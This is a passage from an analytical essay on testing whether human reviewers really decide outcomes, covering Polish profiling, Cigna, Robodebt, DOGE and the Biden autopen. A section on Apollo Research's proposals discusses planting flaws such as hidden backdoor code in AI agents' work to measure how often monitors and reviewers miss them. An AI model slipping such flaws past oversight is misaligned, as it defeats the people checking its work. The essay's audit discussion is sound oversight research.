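A penalty makes a statement more informative if it stops people from making it when it is false. How much it helps depends on why they would have made it. For example, among 100 agencies where the claim is false, 95 heads might still make it. Of these, 15 are lying, 40 do not know whether it is true, 25 are using "decide" loosely and 15 are relying on out-of-date information. A penalty that stopped every liar would leave 80 false claims, and a listener who started at 50 per cent should then put the probability that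 the claim is true at only 55 per cent. If the penalty also covered carelessness, and the heads who were ignorant or out of date checked before speaking, only the 25 who use "decide" loosely would still make the claim, and the probability would be 80 per cent.

Penalties for false statements are hard to apply to the remaining 25, because a vague statement may not be false. The threat of punishment can even make statements vaguer, since a cautious lawyer will replace "humans decide" with "humans are in the loop". Listeners can compare what a leader tells a newspaper with what he signs under threat of punishment. If the signed version is weaker, they should rely on it.

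Penalties also have to be credible. Presto repeatedly made its claims in documents for which the law punishes even negligent falsehoods, and it corrected them only after it learned that the SEC was investigating.

#### Admissions against interest

People rarely invent facts that harm them. Suppose a company that secretly relies on human workers would admit it with probability 0.3, while a company that does not rely on them would falsely say so with probability 0.01. The admission is 30 times as likely if it is true, so it should raise a reader's estimate that the company relies on human workers from 50 per cent to about 97 per cent. The admission is strong evidence even though most companies that secretly rely on human workers would not admit it.

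An admission may still be incomplete. In October 2023 Presto disclosed that people outside the restaurants helped to enter and correct orders, and in November it said that over 70 per cent of orders needed them. It did not explain until December that this figure applied only to the few sites testing its newest version, and that people were involved in every order at most of the others. A listener in November could safely have treated 70 per cent only as a minimum.

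Whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest also depends on the audience. An AI company that tells a regulator how little its staff check the agents' work is making an admission, but if it tells investors the same thing, it may be boasting about its efficiency.

### Whether public statements also bind

A leader's statement may influence what people do, so judging it only as evidence is incomplete. Staff can cite it when they object to a shortcut, courts can enforce it, and voters can punish a minister who breaks it. Meyer and Rowan similarly argue that, in decoupled organisations, public displays of confidence commit staff to making things work behind the scenes. For that reason, they call the resulting good faith "in no way fraudulent".

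This could make an assurance worth more than the calculation suggests. In the original example, the claim is true at about 51 per cent of the agencies that make it. If making it publicly led a third of the others to change their practice, it would become true at about 67 per cent. A leader's promise of human control may therefore do some good even if nobody should take it as proof of what happens today.

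Several senior executives at Presto held the company to its public claims and raised concerns that it was misleading investors or customers. But Presto did not correct its filings until the SEC became involved, so their objections mattered mainly as evidence later on. Courts can do more when the claim is specific. Uber claimed that its staff had reviewed drivers' cases, and the Amsterdam judges tested that claim and rejected it. Voters are less able to test such claims, particularly when a commander promises that people choose the targets but the records are secret.

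A statement binds a leader only if someone outside his control can find out when he breaks it. The head of Ms Reed's agency could make his statement more binding by defining "decides", naming the records that would prove him wrong and letting an auditor see them.

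## Measuring how much the human changes the outcome

An auditor with access to the records of Ms Reed's agency could start with the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that officers change or reject, and the time officers spend on each claim. Software often logs both, so they are easy to collect. Low override rates are well documented in Polish job centres, as are very short reviews at the American insurer Cigna.

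### Override rates in Polish job centres

In 2014 the Polish government began sorting unemployed people into three "profiles" with a computer program. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the program scored each person on 24 questions. It answered eight from data the job centre already held, such as age, sex and length of unemployment. A counsellor interviewed the person to fill in the rest. About a third of the unemployed ended up in the third profile, which shut them out of most forms of help, and they had no right to appeal.

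Counsellors could change the profile the program assigned. According to ministry figures, 49.3 per cent of counsellors did so at least once, but they changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles.

This could mean that the program was nearly always right, but the job centres did not seem to think so. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of the centres told an official evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. A tool can be useless without giving wrong answers, but it would be odd for such critical staff to agree with it more than 99 per cent of the time.

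Counsellors had other reasons to leave a profile unchanged. To change one, they had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also warned them that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend written justifications as a safeguard, but in Poland only counsellors who disagreed with the computer had to write them. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases instead would remove the extra burden on those who disagreed.

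The figure of 0.58 per cent also leaves out some of the counsellors' influence. The program's question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, which did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor would tick "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only problem was the lack of an address. Others looked for a listed problem connected with homelessness, such as poor health. These choices could change the score, but none counted as an override. In a later article, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that counsellors used such workarounds but were also reluctant to correct the program openly.

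Practice also varied between offices. AlgorithmWatch found that the computer's result was final in many areas, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish program, identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on how well staff oversee such a system. Two offices could therefore receive equally good recommendations and override them at very different rates.

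### What an override rate can hide

Even a complete count of overrides would be ambiguous. Let q be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of correct ones that she rejects. The override rate r is:

r = qd + (1 − q)f

The table shows three invented reviewers who each decide 10,000 yes-or-no claims. Rejecting a recommendation reverses it, so rejecting a correct one creates a mistake.

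| Reviewer | q | d | f | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with good software | 2% | 90% | 0 | 1.8% | 20 |
| Inattentive, with poor software | 20% | 9% | 0 | 1.8% | 1,820 |
| Rejects at random, with good software | 2% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 373 |

All three reviewers override 180 recommendations. The careful reviewer removes nine-tenths of the mistakes. The inattentive one leaves nearly a fifth of her claimants with a wrong decision. The reviewer who rejects at random ends up with more mistakes than the 200 the software would have made alone.

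A trend is no easier to interpret. If the rate falls from 5 to 2 per cent over a year, the supplier may have improved the software, or the officers may have stopped reading.

A high override rate doesn't prove good judgement either. In a large experiment, Gaudeul found that people overseeing a fair AI system overrode it to suit their own discriminatory preferences, while those overseeing a discriminatory system shifted their decisions towards its suggestions. If an agency set its officers a target for overrides, they could meet it and still treat more people unfairly.

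### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

A very short time per case is strong evidence that the human reviewer changes little. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal Cigna records showing that, over two months in 2022, the company's doctors refused to pay more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's PXDX system compared each test or procedure with a list of the illnesses for which the company considered it acceptable. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the program marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a company doctor. Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without seeing any patient records. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

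At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take a total of 100 hours across all the doctors involved. Two-minute reviews of just one claim in a hundred would have used all of that time. The doctors therefore cannot have considered more than a tiny share of these claims individually, however competent they were.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. The company repeatedly declined to give details. Its stated purpose is compatible with the 1.2 seconds, since a program can quickly pay some claims and refuse others, and nobody outside Cigna knows how many it paid. Its denial that doctors rejected claims unexamined is harder to reconcile with the records,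 unless the spreadsheet counted something other than refusals, and former Cigna doctors said it counted refusals. The Hospitalist reports that two members of Cigna's health plans have sued the company in California, alleging that it fails to review claims thoroughly and fairly.

The 1.2 seconds shows that Cigna's doctors did not make the decisions, but not that the refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. In one case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The patient was a doctor and unusually persistent.

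Appeals cannot show how often the system was wrong, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. In a letter to the company, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers raised a different group of refusals, those to approve treatment in advance. ProPublica reported that appeals overturned about 80 per cent of certain refusals in that group. If the same rate applied to PXDX, patients would contest five of every 100 refusals and win four, and nobody would check the other 95. The share of wrong refusals could then be anywhere from 4 to 99 per cent.

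Review times can rule out individual judgement when they are very short, but they cannot show that it took place. A later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, described Cigna's targets for other kinds of review. Doctors were supposed to decide requests for advance approval in four minutes and hospital discharges in four and a half. Some complained that they could not do a good job in four minutes. In Poland, the average profiling interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. Four or five minutes is enough for some thought about an easy case but too little for a hard one.

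### Planting known errors

A seeded-flaw test measures d directly by placing known errors among real cases to see how many the reviewers catch. At Ms Reed's agency, an auditor could take old claims that experienced officers have settled from the full files, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and slip them into the ordinary queue. The share of these wrong recommendations that officers reject estimates d. The software's error rate, q, does not affect the result, because the auditor chose which recommendations are wrong.

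Adding old claims with correct recommendations would give an estimate of f as well. The auditor could then work backwards from the override rate to the software's error rate, as long as d and f differ:

q = (r − f) / (d − f)

If officers override 1.8 per cent of real recommendations, catch 9 per cent of the planted errors and never reject a correct recommendation, then about 20 per cent of the real recommendations are wrong. This estimate is valid only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

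American regulators already require similar tests in other fields, as Pistillo and colleagues point out in their report on AI companies for Apollo Research. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of weapons onto live X-ray scans at airports and measures how often its officers spot them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those from patients, with only the examiner knowing the correct results, or face sanctions.

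Errors are harder to plant in office decisions than in laboratory samples or X-ray screening. A laboratory sample has a right answer, but two good officers may disagree about a claim, so the test can use only clear mistakes. Missing a gun projected onto an X-ray image lets no real gun through, whereas approving a planted refusal would close somebody's claim overnight unless the claimant were fictional or the auditor withdrew the case in time.

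#### Apollo's proposals for AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws throughout the work of their AI agents, such as a code change that opens a hidden way into a program. The companies would report how many flaws get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. For decisions reserved for people, the companies would plant flawed proposals from agents and report how many of those proposals people override.

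A combined miss rate for monitors and people is ambiguous, much as an override rate is. Suppose one company's monitors flag 80 per cent of planted flaws for human review and the reviewers recognise all of those, while another company's monitors flag every flaw and the reviewers recognise 80 per cent. Both companies miss 20 per cent, but only the second has weak reviewers. Companies should report the misses at each stage. They could also plant some flaws directly in the reviewers' queue, since people who see only what the monitors flag cannot catch anything else.

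Apollo also proposes measuring the total time between an agent's action and the company's remedy. This time has three parts: the delay before a monitor flags the action, the delay before a person starts reviewing it, and the delay before somebody fixes the problem. In the incident OpenAI disclosed in September, almost nine-tenths of the total time passed after a person began the review, so faster monitors would have made little difference.

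If this total time suddenly rose during a surge of flags, a government could take it as a warning that the reviewers were overwhelmed. But a company could shorten it by letting AI agents resolve the flags, which is why Pistillo and colleagues want those cases reported separately. Reviewers could also shorten it by reading less carefully, so a company should publish its times together with the share of planted flaws its reviewers catch.

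### How many tests, and who suspects one

A reviewer who gets a perfect score on a small test may still miss some flaws. If she misses a share m of all flaws, her chance of catching every one of n planted flaws is (1 − m)ⁿ. With 60 flaws and a miss rate of 4.9 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. Statisticians usually treat results less likely than that as implausible, so a reviewer with no misses in 60 trials may still have a miss rate as high as about one in twenty. To rule out miss rates above 1 per cent, she would have to catch about 300 flaws in a row.

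If one of the sixty claims an officer reviews each day is a plant, the auditor needs 60 working days, or about three months, to complete the smaller test. Testing twenty officers together takes only three days, but an officer who approves everything could go unnoticed. If the other nineteen catch every flaw, the group still scores 95 per cent.

This problem is worse for Apollo's idea of submitting deliberately flawed proposals for major decisions. Suppose an AI company's executives authorise twelve costly training runs and deployments a year. Even with one fake proposal for every genuine one, it would take five years to reach 60 trials. By then the executives would know that half of the proposals they read were fake. The company could test them on old proposals in an open exercise, or test the larger number of staff who vet proposals earlier, but neither would quite test the final decision.

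People who suspect a test also behave differently. Pistillo and colleagues concede in a footnote that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in real life. A bad score is therefore more informative than a good one. If officers miss half the planted errors when they are looking for them, they probably miss at least as large a share of errors in ordinary work. An agency can reduce the problem by planting errors rarely and at irregular intervals, and by having outsiders write them. It may also decide that some suspicion is useful, since an officer who thinks any claim might be a test has a reason to read every claim.

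The kind of error an auditor plants matters as much as the number. Ms Reed's officer might catch every planted arithmetic error and still have approved the refusal, because her summary left out the employer's letter. To test for this failure, the auditor has to remove a decisive document from the summary but leave it in the full file. An officer who never opens the full file would then score zero, and the agency would learn that her mistakes come from missing information rather than carelessness.

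### An entropy measure of responsibility

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, who study how people work with automated systems, proposed a measure of human responsibility that doesn't require planted errors. It quantifies how unpredictable the outcome remains to someone who knows what the machine contributed.

The measure uses entropy, a standard way of quantifying uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome in which "yes" has probability p, entropy in bits is:

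H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. If Z is the outcome and A is the software's recommendation, the human's share is:

R = H(Z | A) / H(Z)

The denominator is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone sees the recommendation. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, averaged over the possible recommendations. If an officer approves every recommendation, the recommendation removes all uncertainty and she scores 0. The table assumes that the software recommends payment and refusal equally often.

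| What the officer does | Score |
|---|---|
| Approves every recommendation | 0 |
| Reverses 0.58% at random | 0.05 |
| Reverses 5% at random | 0.29 |
| Ignores the software and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Reverses every recommendation | 0 |

The officer who tosses a coin gets the maximum score without considering the case. The one who reverses every recommendation changes every outcome but scores 0, because anybody who knows the recommendation can predict her decision. An officer who reverses 5 per cent of recommendations also scores 0.29 if those are exactly the wrong ones, provided they are spread evenly between payments and refusals. The measure captures one kind of influence, which Douer and Meyer aptly call causal responsibility, and does not assess the officer's judgement.

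The scores are also easy to misread. In Anthropic's trial, analysts followed the agent's randomly assigned position on 86 per cent of their analytical choices. If they had followed it equally often in both directions, they would have scored 0.58. Random assignment determined most of their choices, but a reader could take that score to mean that people made most of the decision. Scores also depend on the mix of cases. An officer who reversed 5 per cent of the software's recommendations at random would score 0.29 if it recommended refusing half of claims and 0.49 if it recommended refusing 90 per cent, even though her behaviour was the same.

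An auditor can still treat a low score as a warning. If the software is known to make mistakes and the score is close to zero, the officers are not correcting many of them. A higher score shows only that something other than the recommendation affects the outcome. The auditor then needs to plant errors or review old files to find out whether that other influence is good judgement.

### When software goes wrong by accident

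A software fault can serve as an unplanned test of the people who review the software's output. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A program gave them a risk score for each report, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) compared the scores the workers saw with the scores the program should have shown.

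The workers had changed their decisions when the program arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In later work on the same episode, the researchers found that workers overrode the faulty recommendations appropriately in most cases. They were especially good at avoiding errors of omission, where a score that was too low might have led them not to investigate a child's case.

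This is some of the best evidence that human review can work. The decisions were real, and nobody had planned a test, so the workers could not have changed their behaviour for one. They also relied on factors other than the score, which Ms Reed's officer could hardly do with her one-page summary. The result therefore supports human review where people have information of their own, but it is not a good defence of an officer who has none.

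The researchers also could not detect every error by studying the fault, because their standard was the score the program would have produced if it had worked properly, and that score could itself be wrong. If the program always overrated the risk in poor families, both the faulty and the corrected scores would contain that error, so comparing them would not reveal it.

The researchers did examine racial and socioeconomic disparities, and found that the program's arrival did not significantly change them. The workers' decisions showed smaller disparities than the program would have produced alone. In Gaudeul's experiment, by contrast, some overseers added discrimination of their own. Whether a human reviewer makes a system fairer seems to depend on who the reviewer is and what she knows, so an agency has to check this for its own staff.

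Investigators can measure the software's influence without waiting for a fault. Suppose the benefits software gives each claim a risk score and recommends refusal at 70 or above. Claims that score 69 and 70 should be almost identical on average. If officers pay 80 per cent of the claims at 69 and 15 per cent of those at 70, the recommendation has lowered the chance of payment by 65 percentage points. This difference is Dahl's measure of power, applied to software. An auditor can calculate it from old records, so officers cannot change their behaviour in response. But it covers only borderline claims, where an officer has the least reason to disagree with the software. Days when the software was down would allow a broader comparison, if the claims that arrived on those days were otherwise typical.

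### Who chose the options

All these tests start with a recommendation and measure what the reviewer did with it. They don't measure the influence of the person who decided what the software could recommend, whom Romer and Rosenthal would call the agenda setter.

At Cigna, that person had far more influence than the doctors who signed. In 2014 the company was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can reveal nerve damage from diabetes. Officials considered adding the test to the PXDX list. They estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. They also noted that it would "create a negative customer experience", but they added the test. Doctors who later refused these claims were applying a decision that officials had already made for every claim of this kind.

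A seeded-flaw test could have made Cigna's system look excellent if the auditor had treated the company's list as the standard, because every refusal that matched the list would have counted as correct. To find out whether the list was fair, she would have needed doctors who did not work from it.

In Poland, officials at the labour ministry controlled the questions, the possible answers and the scores. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2020), in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, report that the ministry kept these secret and that parliament never discussed them when passing the law. Mazur (2025) compared the law with the algorithm and found discrepancies that went far beyond technical adaptation and amounted to political decisions. A counsellor could move someone from one profile to another but could not add homelessness to the list of obstacles or create help for people in the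 third profile.

Instead of counting overrides, an auditor investigating such choices has to find out who wrote the list, what they considered including or leaving out, and whether they had the right to decide. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner argued before the Constitutional Court that parliament, not the government, should have decided which personal data the program would use. In 2018 the court agreed that the government had breached the constitution, and the government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

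## What courts, inquiries and documents can establish

An auditor needs an agency's permission to plant errors in its queue, but a court or public inquiry can order people to hand over emails and drafts and question them under oath. Investigators used these powers to identify who had decided what in Australia's Robodebt scandal. The powers have been less effective in two American disputes, over Elon Musk's role in government and over pardons that a machine signed for President Joe Biden.

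### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019 the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people who had received benefits, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The errors came from income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only the total for the year. The Department of Human Services divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

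Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her average for the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 of income in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported none, and would calculate a debt.

Before Robodebt, officers who noticed a mismatch usually asked the person or the employer for payslips. Under the scheme, the department told recipients to explain the mismatch themselves, and if they didn't, the software could use the average. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* recounts that by Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. Yet according to the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015, the way officials assessed income and calculated debts would not change. A minister who read this could reasonably assume that officers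 would still check each case.

The Robodebt Royal Commission, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, investigated how the scheme came about and who was responsible. The government gave it more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified over 303 hours of hearings, according to figures reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commission also published maps by the consulting firm Deloitte showing how officials used tax data to raise debts before and during the scheme. Comparing the two periods is a direct way to test a claim that nothing changed.

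Dated papers showed at what stage the warning about the law was left out. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Staff at Human Services still developed the idea and put it to two ministers, Marise Payne and Scott Morrison, in a February 2015 minute, according to passages of the Commission's report quoted by North Coast Voices. The minute said the plan would need changes to policy and legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet a few weeks later mentioned neither the need for these changes nor averaging.

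The Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. The Commission rejected this as untrue. It also found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the warning had disappeared. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejects the findings against him.

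The evidence indicates that officials designed a process without routine human checks, Morrison took it to Cabinet, and Cabinet approved it based on papers that did not properly describe it. The formal record of Cabinet's decision would have shown only the last step.

Testimony also exposed a minister's private doubts. In 2019 Stuart Robert, the minister then responsible for the scheme, publicly quoted high accuracy figures for its debts. He told the Commission that he had misgivings at the time but felt bound to defend government policy. The Commission replied that he had gone further than that, citing statistics he knew could not be right.

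One of the most damaging documents was a draft in which the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services, in August 2018, that relying on averaging in this way was unlawful. The department never asked the firm to finalise the advice, and the scheme continued for more than a year. An outsider who could see only final documents would not have known the advice existed.

According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), the government agreed in 2020 to reduce to zero all debts based on averaging. The Commission reported more than three years later, in July 2023. It could assign responsibility, but its findings came too late to protect the people who had paid.

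### How far American judges may look

The Commission's job was to find out how and why officials had acted. American judges who review a government decision can usually consider only the written record. The Supreme Court explained why in two rulings from the same long dispute.

In the 1930s the secretary of agriculture set the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The agents complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence, although the law required a full hearing. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the Supreme Court agreed that this would be unlawful if true. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." Under his ruling, assistants could take the evidence and summarise it, but the secretary had to consider it himself before he decided. Under a law with that requirement, an officer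 like Ms Reed's could use a summary but could not sign it without considering the evidence.

Lawyers later questioned the secretary, Henry Wallace, about how closely he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. When the dispute reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time, in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the justices said he should never have had to answer. Justice Felix Frankfurter compared him to a judge, whom nobody may cross-examine about how he reached a decision.

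An official may therefore have a duty to consider the evidence even though challengers have no right to ask him whether he did. The two rulings are compatible because a challenger can still use documents, but they favour an official who leaves few records of how he works.

Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, assuming that officials did their duty properly unless there is clear evidence that they did not. This is practical, because the government could hardly function if everyone who lost a case could question the person who decided it. But the presumption only settles who has to prove what, so a judge who relies on it has not found that the official read the file. European privacy law can instead put the burden of proof on the organisation, as it did when Uber could not satisfy the Amsterdam judges that its human reviews were real.

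Judges may look further if a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Emails and testimony from officials showed that he had started pursuing the question soon after taking office, and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court accepted that he could lawfully add such a question but rejected his explanation as "contrived". The dates were crucial because they showed that Ross had wanted the question before the Justice Department requested it. Ross never testified; the Supreme Court had blocked his sworn pretrial questioning the previous year.

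This exception deals with false reasons, known in law as pretext. Nobody doubted that Ross had made the decision. The exception is less useful against ratification, because a secretary who approves whatever his staff propose may sincerely give their reasons as his own.

### Elon Musk's authority

The same limits have shaped the litigation over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut federal spending. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the Senate must confirm the government's most senior officers, and it never confirmed Elon Musk. He did not need confirmation if he only advised the president, but his opponents argue that he exercised the power of a cabinet member.

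On 17 February 2025 Joshua Fisher, who directed the White House Office of Administration, swore that Musk had "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself". He added that Musk could only advise the president and pass on the president's directives, and was neither an employee of DOGE nor its administrator (Fisher 2025, *Declaration of Joshua Fisher*). The Justice Department relied on this declaration when it told the court that Musk did not make personnel decisions at individual agencies.

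Fisher helped to appoint temporary government employees such as Musk, so he was well placed to know Musk's job title and formal powers. But his declaration doesn't explain how he knew what influence Musk had in practice. Its exception for passing on the president's directives also makes the claim hard to disprove. If Musk told an agency to cancel a contract, he might have been repeating the president's order or giving his own.

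Public statements suggested otherwise. HuffPost's *Trump Ally Elon Musk Is Not Actually In Charge Of DOGE* noted that Trump had said Musk led DOGE, and Fowler (2025) observed that Musk used "we" when talking about its actions. DOGE announced that it had "just TERMINATED a $2.3 MILLION contract" and was shutting down the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran foreign aid.

In March 2026 Judge Tanya Chutkan cited such statements when she refused to dismiss a lawsuit in Washington. Business Standard's *Musk must face lawsuit over alleged unconstitutional role as Trump advisor* quotes her as saying that the complaint "amply alleges" that the head of DOGE made such decisions. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Bid to Kill Embarrassing Musk Lawsuit Fails Miserably* presents the ruling as finding evidence of Musk's power, but at that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true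 and asks whether they would break the law. Chutkan dismissed broader claims about DOGE's firings and cancelled grants but let the claim about appointments continue.

Neither DOGE's statements nor the White House's are independent evidence, meaning evidence whose content the person or body making the claim did not control. DOGE was boasting to people who wanted cuts, so it had a reason to exaggerate its role. The White House was defending a lawsuit in which Musk's authority could make his actions illegal, so it had a reason to play down his role.

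A second case, in Maryland, came closer to testing the claim. In March 2025 Judge Theodore Chuang found that parts of the USAID shutdown were probably unconstitutional and ordered Musk to stop, but the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals soon overruled him. In February 2026 Chuang ordered Musk and other officials to testify (Morley 2026, *Musk, DOGE Face Depositions in USAID Shutdown Lawsuit*). The government invoked the rule that protects high-ranking officials from questioning. Chuang doubted that the rule covered Musk, partly because Musk had left the government, and found that exceptional circumstances justified the questioning even if it did (Law & Crime, *Judge says Trump admin officials must answer questions under oath*).

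On 4 March the Fourth Circuit voted two to one to block the depositions. The majority said Chuang should first have exhausted other ways of getting the information. Judge Roger Gregory disagreed, arguing that only Musk and two other officials could provide relevant information, including who had decided to close USAID's headquarters and website, according to Reuters' *Musk to Avoid Deposition on DOGE, Dismantling Foreign Aid Agency* (2026). WMAR's *Appeals court again rebuffs Maryland judge's crusade against Elon Musk & DOGE* reports that Musk may still have to testify later.

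Government lawyers also argued that Musk was only a consultant and that authorised civil servants had signed the official decisions, according to UNN's *Court blocks Musk's testimony in USAID liquidation case by DOGE decision*, which relays Bloomberg. The benefits agency defended its refusal to Ms Reed in the same way. The signatures establish formal authority, but the officials may have signed because Musk told them to. Messages from the hours before each signature could show who proposed the decision and whether anyone tried to refuse.

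Investigators have found out more about how DOGE selected grants to cancel. In May 2026 a judge ruled a mass termination of grants unlawful and said DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics to carry it out. DOGE staff had earlier described using ChatGPT and keywords related to diversity, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). Their account covers the earlier steps of the decision, when somebody chose which grants to list, but it does not establish how much ChatGPT's answers changed that list.

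DOGE expired on 4 July 2026. That September a judge dismissed a separate case about its role in Treasury payments. The programme had ended, and there was not enough evidence that anyone had withheld payments (Moore, 2026, *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended*). None of these rulings finally settled whether Musk made decisions or merely advised.

### The autopen dispute

Biden's staff used an autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature, to sign many grants of clemency, which include pardons and shortened sentences. The Washington Examiner's *Biden’s staff approved mass last-minute pardons with autopen* cites a Pew Research Center total of 4,245 grants by Biden, 96 per cent of them made between October 2024 and January 2025.

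In October 2025 the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee concluded that Biden had declined mentally and that his aides had "exercised presidential authority" (*Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency*, 2025). It declared that decisions "should be considered void" if there was not enough documentation from the time to show that Biden had made them (quoted in The Daily Signal). A House committee cannot cancel a pardon, so it asked the Justice Department to investigate.

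Biden had already told the New York Times, "I made every decision" (Axios, *Biden defends frequent autopen use at end of term*, 2025). House Oversight Democrats (2025) replied that none of the 14 former officials the committee questioned could identify an order or grant of clemency that aides had issued without his knowledge or authorisation. They also pointed out that Trump had said of his own proclamation on deportations, "I didn't sign it", and that he said other people had handled it. Under the majority's standard, that proclamation would also need proof that the president had authorised it.

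In *House Republicans unveil Biden autopen report, but offer little new information*, the Associated Press reporters Brown and Cappelletti (2025) found no concrete evidence in the majority's report that aides had acted without Biden's knowledge. But most of the witnesses were close aides who would have had to confess to serious misconduct to say otherwise, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same testimony from people with nothing to lose. Three of the 14, including Biden's doctor, declined to answer questions under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from incriminating themselves, so it means little that they identified no order issued without his knowledge. Innocent aides also had good reason to keep quiet, because a hostile administration was looking for people to prosecute.

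<br>

#### What a signature can prove

A signature in ink would show that Biden had held the paper, though he might not have read it. An autopen signature shows only that somebody operated the machine, not whether Biden had studied the case or even heard of it.

Under American law, a pardon can be valid even if the president did not sign it personally. The Justice Department has maintained for nearly a century that presidents need not sign pardons themselves. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that clemency needs no signature if there is proof that the president made the decision, according to Racket News' *Timeline*. The validity of Biden's clemency grants therefore depends on what he decided, and the answer differs between the types of clemency.

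The key record for the pardons of Biden's relatives and other prominent people is an email from his chief of staff, Jeff Zients. Biden met senior aides on 19 January 2025, his last full day in office. Axios reports that Zients then emailed a larger group of aides to say that he, Zients, approved "the use of the autopen" for every pardon on a list. The majority's theory is that aides were using the president's power, but Zients may have been passing on what Biden had decided at the meeting. The email shows that Zients gave his approval after the meeting, but doesn't settle what Biden said there.

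For the large groups of prisoners, Biden and his aides say he approved the criteria after long discussions and left staff to apply them. On that account, "I made every decision" is true of the rules but not of each name. He could still have had a lot of influence, since a president who sets clear rules may affect the results more than one who signs thousands of names he doesn't recognise. How much he had depends on how much discretion the rules left to staff. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) reports internal emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct some of the grants, so somebody had to settle those doubts after the president's part was over.

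An internal White House memo is better evidence of ratification than anything about the autopen. Washington Examiner's *Biden's team wanted him to sign pardons by hand, not autopen* quotes the memo as saying that in the previous round of clemency "the Vice President’s approval was sufficient to obtain his approval". Biden may have trusted Kamala Harris's judgement without forming his own view of the candidates. But the memo also says that he had previously asked his lawyers to discuss candidates with him, and that his review could take days or weeks. The memo suggests that his involvement varied, not that his aides had taken over.

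#### What a missing record can prove

Leaked documents show that the National Archives looked for Biden's approval of the commutations of nearly every federal death sentence and could "not find a version" that recorded it, according to The Washington Times (2025). The missing record is weaker evidence that Biden didn't make the decision himself if his staff often failed to record decisions he did make.

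Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Biden made a particular decision, and assumes that no approval would be on file if he hadn't. If staff recorded 95 per cent of his real decisions, a missing record should lower the reader's estimate to about 5 per cent. If they recorded only 40 per cent, it should fall to about 38 per cent. The committee's majority complained that record-keeping in the Biden White House was extremely lax. If so, its argument from missing records is weaker, because careless staff would often have failed to record real decisions.

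There is further evidence that Biden approved the death sentence commutations. The White House announced them in his name four weeks before he left office, and he never disowned them. Aides could have written the announcement, but Biden would have had a strong reason to object if he had discovered that they had spared dozens of prisoners without asking him.

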